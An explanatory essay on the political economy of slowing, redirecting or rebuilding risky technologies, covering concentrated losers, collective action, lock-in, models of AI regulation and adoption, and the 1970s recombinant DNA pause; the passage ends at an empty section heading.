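# The political economy of slowing, redirecting or rebuilding risky technologies

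## What it costs to change a technology's course, and who pays

The political economy of risky technologies is the study of who gains and who loses when a society tries to make a technology less dangerous, and how those gains and losses shape what governments manage to do. Its cases include leaded petrol, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, coal, nuclear power and, more recently, the most capable AI systems. Often a few firms, workers, regions or states would lose heavily from the change, while everyone else would gain a little. Economists call these concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. Such a change can fail even when it is well worth making, because the people who would lose have far more reason to fight over it than the people who would gain.

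### Slowing, redirecting and rebuilding

Slowing a technology means reducing the pace at which people develop or adopt it, up to a full stop. Suppose a city imposes a moratorium, or temporary stop, on new licences for rental electric scooters for a year while its hospitals count the injuries. The cost is forgone income: rental firms miss a year of expected fares, but they don't have to scrap working scooters. Would-be riders also go without the service, and if the scooters turn out to be safe, the city gains only that knowledge. Forgone income is hard to count because nobody ever received it. Some of the losers may also be firms that would have entered the market later and so have no employees or lobbyists yet.

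Redirecting means moving investment and use from a risky technology to a safer one that serves the same purpose, as when a family replaces a petrol car with an electric one. Nearly 10% of the new cars sold in Australia in 2024 were electric, according to the Grattan Institute, a think tank. The family loses little if its old car was worn out, but the owners of refineries and engine factories can lose a great deal because they paid for equipment that they expected to run for decades.

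Such equipment can become a stranded asset. EFRAG's *Stranded asset*, a 2026 glossary entry from the body that drafts the European Union's sustainability reporting standards, defines the term as an asset or firmly planned investment that can no longer earn a return before the end of its economic life because of changes in regulation, markets, technology or the environment. If a plant cost 800 million dollars, should run for 40 years and is written off evenly, a new rule that closes it after 15 years leaves 500 million dollars of value on the books. The owner fights to keep the remaining 25 years of earnings, which may be worth more or less than that. The fight tends to get harder with time because equipment, skills, habits and political interests build up around a technology and make it more difficult to abandon (lock-in).

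Rebuilding means replacing the risky parts of a system while people continue to depend on it. About 5 million Australian homes, 2 million of them in the state of Victoria, burn gas for cooking, hot water or heating. This gas use produces roughly 2% of national emissions, and the Grattan Institute points out that every one of these homes must switch for the country to reach net zero. The appliances are ordinary, and the expense lies in converting each house while its residents still need hot water. For a time, somebody also has to maintain the old network alongside the new equipment.

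### The groups that lose

Climate policy has produced the most careful accounting of losers. The political scientist Fergus Green's working paper *Transition policy for climate change mitigation* (2018) names four main groups: owners of carbon-intensive business assets, workers in those businesses, communities whose economies depend unusually heavily on them, and owners of carbon-intensive household assets. Little in this list is specific to carbon. Shareholders in a threatened firm can sell their shares at a loss and buy others, but a fifty-year-old miner can't exchange thirty years of mining skill for skill in another trade, and a town can't move.

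Household assets such as boilers, cars and stoves are easy to overlook because each is small. The Grattan Institute observes that wealthier homeowners in Australia save money by installing solar panels and leaving gas, while many others have no choice but to stay with the more expensive fuel. Losses of this kind can lead people to protest. *The distributional effects of climate policy* cites France's Yellow Vest protests as a case of discontent over a planned climate measure.

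Losses on financial assets are distributed differently. RenewEconomy, an energy news site, reported researchers' estimates that only 3.5% of American losses from stranded fossil fuel assets would fall on the poorer half of the population. Compensating poorer people for their share would cost about $12 billion in the United States and $9 billion in Europe. These sums are small for governments, but they cover only lost wealth, not the jobs that workers without shares or pension funds could also lose.

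Green and Gambhir (2019), in *Transitional assistance policies for just, equitable and smooth low-carbon transitions*, add countries that depend heavily on the threatened assets to the list. Colgan, Jessica Green and Hale, in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, cite Saudi Arabia, which worked to undermine the scientific report behind the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They interpret this as an attempt to stop anyone from acting on climate change, since action by anyone would reduce the value of Saudi Arabia's main export.

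A state may also resist because it fears falling behind its rivals, even if it owns few threatened assets. Its firms would bear the cost of a strict rule, while competitors abroad would not. Tariffs on goods from countries with laxer climate rules are one answer, but Colgan and colleagues expect them to strain the open trading system. Tariffs would not help much where a technology has military uses, because the state fears military weakness rather than lost sales.

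A group fights harder when it would have less left after losing. Colgan and colleagues use the term "existential politics" only for conflicts in which an actor could completely lose something of central importance. An oil company facing the end of oil has much less to bargain over than a firm expecting thinner margins, which can negotiate how much it loses.

### What each side would rationally spend

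Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms a total of $1 billion and bring 300 million people $3 billion in benefits. The net benefit to the country would be $2 billion, but the average firm would lose $200 million while the average person would gain only $10.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why the firms often win anyway, and he restated the argument in *collective action* (2008), an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*. A benefit such as clean air or the defeat of a regulation goes to every member of a group, including those who did nothing to obtain it. So when deciding whether to contribute, each member weighs its whole contribution against only its own share of the resulting benefit. That share is a tenth in a group of ten identical members and a millionth in a group of a million.

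In the example, political spending pays only if it costs less than the change in the odds multiplied by the spender's own stake. One percentage point on the rule's chance of passing is then worth the following:

| | Five firms | 300 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Total at stake | $1,000 million | $3,000 million |
| Stake of each member | $200 million | $10 |
| Value of one percentage point to each member | $2 million | 10 cents |
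| Value of one percentage point to the whole group | $10 million | $30 million |

If a campaign that shifts the odds by one point costs 5 million dollars, no firm would fund it alone, since each would get back only 2 million. But five firms can meet, agree to pay 1 million each, and notice at once if one has not paid. Each firm would then gain 1 million after paying its share.

The public could buy an equally effective campaign on far better terms. It would cost each person less than 2 cents and improve the odds of the rule passing by enough to be worth 10 cents to them. But the public faces a free rider problem. One person's 2 cents makes no measurable difference, and people who don't contribute still benefit if the rule passes, so nobody has a reason to pay. Collecting 2 cents from each person would also cost more than 2 cents, and most people value an hour of their time at more than the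 10 dollars at stake, so they have little reason to spend it reading about the rule. The rational contribution from each of the 300 million people is therefore about zero, although as a group they have three times as much to gain as the firms have to lose.

If the five firms differed in size, the result could be even more lopsided. A firm with 600 million of the 1,000 million dollars at stake would value one point at 6 million dollars and would pay for the campaign by itself. The other four would benefit without paying, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

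Large groups do sometimes organise, which Olson attributed to selective incentives that reward only individuals who contribute or penalise only those who don't. A union can make membership a condition of the job, and American farm organisations have deducted their dues from the rebates that farmers get from cooperatives. Consumers have nothing comparable, and Olson knew of no major country where most of them belonged to an organisation working mainly in their interest. This further disadvantages the people a safety rule would protect, because they usually have no organisation, while workers in a threatened industry may already have a union.

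Actual political spending fits the theory only in part. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) examines a puzzle the economist Gordon Tullock posed in 1972, which is why firms give far less than the stakes would justify. American defence contractors and their staff gave 13.2 million dollars to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government bought about 134 billion dollars' worth of goods and services from the industry. Dairy producers gave 1.3 million and received price supports worth almost 1 billion. Two in five of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, the legal vehicle for such gifts. By the paper's count, three in four earlier studies did not support the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. Firms can also seek influence in other ways, such as lobbying, but these figures are a good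 reason to treat the 200 million dollars in the example as the most a firm would spend, not as a forecast.

Lobbying records allow a closer test. The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits, passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. Ashwin Rode and Kyle Meng estimated how the bill would have changed each listed firm's share price and found that firms with more to gain or lose spent more on lobbying, a finding that agrees with Olson.

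The firms expected to gain from the bill outspent those expected to lose, yet the losers' lobbying had more effect on its chances. Rode and Meng calculated that lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, at an expected cost to society of 60 billion dollars. Those percentages come from a game-theoretic model, not direct observation. If they are even roughly right, opponents of a change have an advantage that group size cannot explain, since both sides here were firms. The data do not include the general public, the largest group of winners.

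### When costs and benefits are concentrated or diffuse

Some rules with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits do pass, though Olson's argument, taken alone, would suggest that they hardly ever do. James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, pointed to the car safety laws of the 1960s, which Congress passed over the objections of well-organised businesses. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, describes the scheme that Wilson built in 1973 and 1974 to account for such differences. It sorts policies by whether their costs fall on few or many, and whether their benefits do. The table below uses Wilson's own later names. Its examples, apart from the car safety laws, come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups.

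| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Costs concentrated | Interest-group politics: telecom rules that set cable companies against satellite providers | Entrepreneurial politics: American car safety laws of the 1960s |
| Costs diffuse | Client politics: limits on new airlines under the US Civil Aeronautics Board | Majoritarian politics: a tax-funded programme to find and divert dangerous asteroids |

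Client politics, in which a small group benefits and the cost is spread across many people, suits an industry best. From 1938 until the late 1970s the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly between American states and what fares they could charge, and it used that power to keep new airlines out and fares up. Each passenger paid a little more, and passengers had no organisation to object for them. In the cable and satellite dispute both sides can afford lawyers, so neither wins for good. Few people oppose asteroid defence or lobby for it.

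Most attempts to slow, redirect or rebuild a risky technology start in the entrepreneurial cell. It is named for the politician or campaigner who does the organising that the beneficiaries will not do, often after a disaster or scandal has caught the public's attention. Wilson thought the sponsors of such bills had little incentive to look for terms the losers could accept, because the bills draw their support from moral appeal, usually against a named company or industry, and compromise would weaken that appeal.

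The table is harder to apply than it looks. Gustavsson asked what baseline Wilson had in mind. Cutting the top tax rate from 65% to 60% benefits a few people compared with the existing tax, but still leaves them with a slightly smaller burden compared with no tax at all. Technology rules have the same ambiguity. A factory owner made to stop polluting a river can call this a new cost, while the people downstream can call it the end of a free privilege. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* objects that politics itself determines where costs and benefits fall, and instead sorts policies by which side has organised.

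The benefits of a safer technology are also sometimes concentrated. Colgan and colleagues note that owners of coastal property and fisheries have a great deal to lose from climate change, so they have strong reasons to fight for climate policy. Makers of a substitute technology may have similarly strong reasons to support a rule that favors it. A rule that begins with 300 million indifferent beneficiaries can gain a few determined ones, which moves it into the interest-group cell, where its chances are better.

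### Five questions for comparing cases

Leaded petrol and frontier AI have little in common as technologies. Five questions make it possible to compare the politics of changing them.

1. Who paid? The answer should name the group and say whether it lost income it had hoped for, owned assets that became stranded, or had to pay for conversion work.

2. Who gained, and did any of them gain enough individually to organise?

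3. Was there a substitute? Its price and readiness matter, and so does its ownership. An incumbent, a firm that lives off the existing technology, has less to fear from a ban if it can sell the replacement.

4. How did governments treat the losers? Green and Gambhir distinguish four strategies: compensation for financial losses, of which a buyout is the strongest form; exemption from the new rule, including the "grandfathering" of existing plants; help with adjustment, such as retraining or grants for new equipment; and a broader package that also looks after the social life of the affected places. They devised the scheme for decarbonisation, but in Climate Policy's *Strategies and policies for ‘just transitions’ away from fossil fuels* (2019) they say that it can be adapted to many other structural transitions. A government can also do nothing, or promise help that a later government withdraws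 (the commitment problem).

5. How long did it take from the first serious warning to the change? The end date is usually a matter of record, although a ban on new sales can come decades before the last old machine stops running. The starting date takes more judgement. A warning counts as serious if it came from people with relevant knowledge who gave evidence that others could check at the time, whether or not anyone in power listened.

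## How a minority that stands to lose can block a change

Olson's argument rests on a difference in effort, since the losers organise and most of the winners do not. But a change that would help most people can fail even if everyone votes and nobody lobbies. Voters may not know whether they will be among the winners, and those who expect to lose may not believe that anyone will compensate them. Delay can add to the problem, because a technology usually becomes harder to dislodge as it spreads.

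### Voters who don't know whether they will gain

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) is about free trade, but its argument applies to any change whose winners nobody can identify in advance. Suppose a town of 100 voters must decide whether to replace an old, polluting industry with a cleaner one. Forty of them work elsewhere and know they will each gain, say, $5,000 a year. The other 60 work in the old industry. Twenty of these will find better jobs and also gain $5,000 a year each, while 40 will each lose $4,000 a year, but none of the 60 knows which group they will be in.

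| Voters | Number | What each will actually get | What each expects before the vote | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work elsewhere | 40 | +5 | +5 | For |
| In the old industry, will find better jobs | 20 | +5 | −1 | Against |
| In the old industry, will not | 40 | −4 | −1 | Against |

Each of the 60 has a one in three chance of gaining 5 and a two in three chance of losing 4, for an average loss of 1, so the proposal fails by 60 votes to 40. It would have raised the town's total income by 140 and left 60 people better off. If everyone had known their own future, it would have passed by 60 to 40. The voters calculate correctly, and if they disliked risk they would oppose the change even more.

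Uncertainty can also help a bad proposal pass. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 70% of voters will lose a little and 30% will gain a lot, but so few know their own fate that everyone expects to gain and votes in favour. Once the proposal has passed, people find out how they fared and the losing majority can repeal it, but when a good proposal fails, nobody learns anything, so a second vote goes the same way as the first. Workers who expect a repeal have less reason to pay for retraining, and may reject a change they would have accepted if it were permanent.

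Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s all opened their economies to trade under authoritarian governments, against the wishes of business. Business then became the policy's strongest defender. The model predicts this, since many firms could not have known beforehand that they would do well. But Fernandez and Rodrik chose these countries as the leading cases of liberalisation in the developing world, so we can learn little from them about forced reforms that turned out badly.

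Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, used the same trade model to argue that reforms may last better than Fernandez and Rodrik suggest. A reform gives people a reason to move into the activities that benefit from it, and those who have moved will vote to keep it. This gives less reason to expect repeal, but the first vote is just as hard to win, because the 60 workers in the town would still vote no.

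### Promises that a later majority can break

The obvious remedy is to pay the losers. Suppose the town promises 4.5 to each of the 40 people who lose 4, and raises the 180 it needs by charging each of the 60 winners 3. Every winner then keeps 2, and every loser comes out ahead by 0.5. The 60 workers in the old industry now expect to gain 1 each on average instead of losing 1, so the proposal passes unanimously.

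The promise only works if workers believe it. After the change, the 60 winners know who they are, and they have the votes to stop paying. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that transfer schemes of this kind can give the new majority a reason to renege. Workers who see this coming again expect a loss of 1, so they vote no.

In private life, contracts solve much of this problem. The Coase theorem holds that if bargaining is costless and people can enforce their agreements, they will reach the efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal rights. A factory that gains more from polluting than its neighbours lose can pay them to put up with it, and a court will enforce the agreement. If politics worked the same way, the winners from a safer technology would always pay the losers to accept it, and no worthwhile change would fail for long.

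The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that there is no such theorem for politics, because whoever would have to enforce the deal is also one of the parties to it. A government that signs a contract with a mining company can later change the law under which the company would sue. Those who hold power can't fully commit not to use it later, and a group that gives up power can't be sure its successors will keep the promises they made in return. The two sides may therefore be unable to strike a bargain even when both see that it would benefit them.

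In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the idea in a laboratory. Players reached better outcomes when the rules gave them more ways to bind themselves, even when doing so meant redistributing political power. The game had no parties or elections, so the result shows that people respond to the problem, but not how much the problem matters in a legislature.

The risk that promised compensation won't be paid probably matters a great deal when a whole industry closes. The losers usually make their concession at once, while the compensation arrives over many years and several changes of government. Closure also weakens the people who would have to defend the deal. A working mine has a union, an employer with lobbyists and a town full of voters who care about one issue. Ten years after it shuts, many of those voters have moved or retired, and a government that cuts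 their payments has less to fear from them. Paying up front avoids this problem but shifts the risk to the government, because an owner who has already been paid can still lobby to reopen.

### Groups that fear losing power

A group may therefore care more about its political position than about any particular sum. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that a group strong enough to block a profitable new technology may do so because the technology threatens its power. If the group were sure of keeping power, it would do better to allow the technology and tax the profits, but it can't tax anyone once it has lost power.

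Their model has a monopolist who also controls the government and faces a rival with a better technology. Blocking the rival pays if

(q − s) × T + P − s × R > C

Here q is the monopolist's chance of staying in power after blocking the rival, and s is the chance after letting the rival in. T is the value of being able to tax everyone else while in power, P is the profit from the old technology, R is what the monopolist could raise by taxing the rival, and C is the cost of blocking.

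Suppose T is 100, P is 10, R is 15 and C is 5. If the monopolist is sure to stay in power either way, blocking gains 10 in profit but gives up 15 in tax, so the monopolist lets the rival in. If letting the rival in would cut the chance of staying in power from 100% to 80%, the left side becomes 20 + 10 − 12, or 18. That is above the cost of 5, so the monopolist blocks. The decision changes because of the threat to the monopolist's power, since the old business is worth 10 in both cases.

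Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why railways spread so unevenly. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and the German states 5,856, against 1,357 in the Habsburg empire and 501 in Russia. Landowners dominated politics in all four places, and industry threatened their rents. But British landowners could rely on the House of Lords to protect them, and German landowners later won agricultural tariffs through an alliance with industrialists. Neither group tried to stop industrialisation. In Russia and the Habsburg empire the elites feared that railways and factories would bring revolution, so they held both back. Russia changed course only after it lost the Crimean War, when the tsars saw that backwardness made them vulnerable to foreign armies.

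Four countries are too few to test the argument well, and they differed in many other ways that affect how much railway track a country lays. Acemoglu and Robinson call their own account of why the elites differed speculative. The Luddites, English weavers who fought the machines that put them out of work, are better evidence for part of the argument. They were desperate but had little political power, and they failed to stop the machines.

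In a modern democracy, income and power are harder to separate because a company's money, staff and suppliers are also its means of influence. The distinction still helps to explain behaviour that looks wasteful. An industry may reject generous terms for closing because, once closed, it could not hold the government to them. It may also accept a change that lowers its income if it expects to keep its political power, as British landowners accepted industrialisation.

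### Why waiting makes control harder

The strength of each side changes as a technology spreads, usually in favour of the technology. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, set out what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In his example, manufacturers could have changed the car's design without much trouble in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

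Lock-in causes much of the difficulty of changing a technology later, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, stresses its political side. To make mistakes easier to correct, Collingridge advised keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones that need specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite his dilemma but neglect his remedies.

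The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how a technology can become entrenched without anyone planning it. Many technologies have increasing returns, meaning they become more attractive as more people adopt them. Makers learn from experience, and users benefit from one another. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains from using the same track gauge as the lines it connects to. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, pictures an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. If one side happens to get ahead, everyone soon joins it, whether or not it is the better side.

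*Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reproduces the numbers below from a later paper by Arthur. They show what the next adopter gets from each of two technologies.

| Number who have already adopted it | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first person chooses A because it yields 10 and B yields 4. That makes A slightly better for the second person, who also chooses it, and so on. After 100 adoptions A yields 20, although B would have yielded 34 if everyone had chosen it instead. No individual has made a mistake, and none can gain by switching alone, since a lone user of B gets 4.

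With the same numbers, changing course costs more the longer a government waits. At the start, a government that wanted B would have to subsidise the first 20 adopters, at a total cost of about 63, before B's payoff matched A's 10. If it waited until 100 people had adopted A, it would have to subsidise 54 new adopters of B, at a total cost of about 435, before B's payoff passed 20. This rising cost helps to explain why Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, warned that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily undo lock-in.

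Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck like this. If B is so much better at scale, its owner could pay the early subsidy of 63 and recover the money from later customers. Buyers can also look ahead, as they did when they bought CD players before most music was available on disc. Liebowitz and Margolis also found the famous cases weak. The best-known evidence that the standard QWERTY keyboard is inferior came from a US Navy study supervised by August Dvorak, who had designed the rival keyboard. Sony's Betamax video format lost to VHS despite a two-year lead.

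These are good objections to Arthur's account of keyboards and video recorders, but they are less convincing for risky technologies, because a safer product often benefits bystanders. Buyers won't pay much extra to protect strangers, so the owner of the safer product can't recover the cost of an early subsidy. Liebowitz and Margolis also concede that they are less confident about law and politics, where nobody can buy out a bad arrangement and keep the gains from replacing it.

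Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that an industry gains political power while its regulator is still learning which rules would be best. In that time the industry acquires money, employees, public sympathy and a presence in more electoral districts. If the regulator needs ten years to understand the harm and the industry needs eight to become too strong to control, the regulator will find the right rule too late to impose it. Callander gives the warning example of cryptocurrency, whose firms became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections.

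The firms that arrive first can also lobby against competitors for technical standards that suit their own products. Newcomers then have a reason to copy the established approach even if they have a better one. Callander considers this kind of lock-in pure waste, whereas the kind Arthur described brings some benefits from accumulated experience.

Callander assumes that most harms come to light only through use, so slowing the industry doesn't necessarily help the regulator. A smaller industry is politically weaker, but it also produces less evidence of harm. He therefore proposes to loosen the link between commercial and political strength. A legislature could create an independent agency before the industry is powerful, or keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from those that employ the most voters. Callander gives no data on how fast industries gain political strength,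 so we can only guess how much time a regulator has in any particular case.

### Adopting slowly or learning from use

Politics aside, a society may have reason to adopt a risky technology slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be dangerous. If a disaster happens, some sectors will be unable to return to the old technology. The paper's example is AI in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it had clearly harmed learning. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so in the model it is better to adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and wait before using it in the others.

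A sector should adopt the technology only when the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss:

extra output > (chance that the technology is dangerous) × (yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it is) × (chance of being stuck with it) × (value of everything lost afterwards)

Suppose a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and 110 with the new one, a gain of 10. There is a 20% chance that the new technology is dangerous. If it is, there is a 5% chance of disaster each year, and after a disaster the sector has a 50% chance of being stuck with the new technology. A stuck sector loses the old output, which is worth 2,500 in today's money if it grows by 1% a year and the discount rate is 5%. It also suffers net damage of 55 a year, growing at 3%, which is worth another 2,750. The expected loss from adopting is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 5,250, or about 26 a year. This exceeds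 the gain of 10, so the sector should wait until the estimated chance of danger falls below 7.6%. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the estimate from 20% to about 8%.

In the model, faster growth can make waiting more attractive. If the new technology grows at 4% a year instead of 3%, so does the damage, and the total loss rises from 5,250 to 8,000. The sector should then wait until the chance of danger falls below 5%. A short delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. But faster growth also widens the new technology's lead over the old one, which can favour earlier adoption at first. Private firms will adopt too soon in any case if they don't bear all the damage, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that vary by sector, or a temporary ban in the most dangerous ones.

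All this assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite assumption, that harms appear only when the technology is used. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

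Suppose that full adoption of a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, that there is a 35% chance that it also does 30 of damage in each, and that people value the second period at 90% of the first. The technology loses 0.5 a period on average, so it isn't worth adopting if society can't learn from using it. But if adoption is reversible, the best choice is to adopt it everywhere at once. Society expects to lose 0.5 in the first period but finds out for certain whether the technology is harmful. It then drops the technology if it is harmful and otherwise gains 10 in the second period, which makes the whole plan worth about 5.4. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption at the start loses on average, and the best choice is to start with a little under half the economy and expand if nothing goes wrong.

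Both arguments can be right about different harms. Scientists can test whether a chemical poisons rats without selling any of it, but they can't test in a laboratory what a new medium will do to an election. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments instead of a pause, which makes sense where a small trial would reveal the harm. Small trials would miss harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses a technology, or that take decades to develop.

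Callander's argument makes Gans's case for rapid adoption harder to accept. Gans treats reversibility as a fixed feature of the technology, but for Callander it declines as the industry gains influence. A country might be technically able to switch a system off in an afternoon even if its legislature won't vote to do it. Rapid adoption would then produce evidence about the technology while strengthening the group most likely to resist acting on that evidence. Anyone who wants to learn by using a technology therefore has good reason to settle first how it would be withdrawn, while the industry is still small.

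### When concentrated interests lose

Despite these mechanisms, threatened groups often lose, Trebilcock argues in *The political economy of policy transitions*. From the 1980s many countries sold state-owned companies and deregulated whole industries, and over the same period environmental, health and safety rules multiplied. Concentrated interests often opposed these changes. A theory in which politicians, officials and favoured industries form an unbreakable alliance can't explain why they happened. Trebilcock gives much of the credit to political leaders who softened the losses and appealed to voters' values as well as their interests.

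The objection refutes the idea that a determined minority has a veto. It does not show that blocking is rare, since Trebilcock lists reforms that passed and doesn't count those that failed or say how long the successes took. It is also consistent with the models, since Fernandez and Rodrik expect some reforms to become popular once people can see who gained, and Acemoglu and Robinson expect groups to give way if their power is safe. The remaining claim is that threatened groups can often delay a change, weaken it or make the public pay for it.

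The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger raised a different objection in 2020. They argued that the main conflict over climate policy is within countries, between the groups that would pay for it and those that would benefit. Many scholars instead explain weak climate policy by free-riding between countries, where each would rather let the others bear the cost of cutting emissions. If that were the main obstacle, whether a government acted would depend on whether others did. Aklin and Mildenberger found little good evidence of this. Governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries were doing, and whether or not a treaty was in place to deter free-riders.

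This supports most of the mechanisms above, which all work inside a single country, and counts against the common assumption that a treaty must come first. If the conflict is domestic, a government can make progress alone by dealing with the domestic groups that stand to lose, and a treaty that does not change the position of coal companies and their workers may achieve very little. Warnings that foreign rivals will take business may also be partly a tactic in that conflict, since a threatened industry has good reason to make them.

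Aklin and Mildenberger do not rule out free-riding. They note that much of the evidence fits both free-riding and domestic conflict over climate policy, which is a reason to doubt either explanation. Governments may also have ignored what their neighbours did because most climate policies so far have been cheap enough to adopt alone, and deeper cuts could make them more attentive. The finding is hardest to extend to technologies with military uses, because a country that gives up a weapon alone may be vulnerable to a rival that kept it.

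## Restraint before an industry exists, in recombinant DNA and mirror life

If a technology becomes harder to control as an industry grows around it, it should be easiest to stop before anyone earns a living from it. A regulator would still be ahead in Callander's race, though Collingridge's dilemma means it would have little evidence of harm. Biologists have twice called for restraint this early, in 1974 over recombinant DNA and in 2024 over mirror life. Waiting cost little money both times. But scientists in the 1970s were an organised group with something to lose, and they helped defeat binding laws before much of an industry existed.

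### How biologists paused their own work

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the controversy over it to an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, began preparing in 1971. Berg wanted to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object that the work might put tumour virus genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg gave up the experiment.

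By 1973 other biologists had found a much easier way to join DNA from different species. Time's *Doomsday* reported that some researchers were already asking for the materials to do the kind of experiment Berg had dropped. Biologists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy chose Berg to lead the inquiry. His panel included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. In July 1974 Berg, Boyer, Cohen and eight others published a letter in the journal Science asking colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. Scientists stopped those experiments, although the letter had no legal force.

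In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and proposed four levels of containment.

| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
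|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting animal virus genes into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, host bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
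| High | Work that could produce a severely dangerous organism | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |

They advised against doing a few experiments at all for the time being, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4 by their physical barriers, and host bacteria from EK1 to EK3 by how unlikely they were to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could trade one kind of protection for the other. To clone unsorted fragments of primate DNA, for instance, they could use a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host. The guidelines were binding only on researchers funded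 by the NIH.

### Who paid for the wait, and what scientists gained

The pause lasted about seven months. The burden fell on researchers who had to delay experiments, and probably most heavily on the youngest. Fredrickson describes a fiercely competitive field in which a newcomer spent years learning specialised techniques and had to choose a subject ripe for discovery. A professor could work on something else for a year, but a young scientist on a short contract might lose the chance to establish a reputation. Future patients may also have waited slightly longer for new drugs, though none of them could have known it.

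The researchers were also among the people most at risk, since an escaped organism would probably have infected laboratory workers first. This gave them a selfish reason for caution, unlike an oil company asked to prevent flooding on another continent.

In return, scientists kept control of the rules. The Asilomar statement said that protection should start strict and change as knowledge improved. NIH's guidelines were much easier to relax than a statute would have been, because NIH could loosen them without asking a legislature. It began to do so in 1978.

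Outsiders soon intervened despite the scientists' self-regulation. In the summer of 1976, Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory alarmed residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council, led by Mayor Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, obtained a temporary halt to the riskier work, and gave the decision to a review board of residents who did not work in the field. After months of hearings, the board reached roughly the same conclusion as the experts. Early in 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. The dispute delayed Harvard's work by only months.

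Congress came closer to imposing lasting burdens. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers sponsored bills that would have extended the rules to private laboratories and given them the force of law. Universities and scientific societies lobbied against strict versions, and none of the bills passed. This fits Olson's theory well, because the scientists were a small, organised group and the public was large and unorganised. But by the middle of that year specialists had also concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium E. coli was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, so some legislators may have decided that the danger was smaller than they had feared.

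Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the dispute, describes half a decade of recriminations before science and the public reconciled. He thinks the scientists' self-imposed restrictions put at risk the freedom their work depended on. Berg seems to have had doubts too. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, he told a television interviewer in March 1977 that speaking out had been right at the time but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to choose again. Raising an alarm early may therefore harm scientists in ways unrelated to lost sales, and others who see that harm have a reason to keep quiet.

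### The first biotechnology firms

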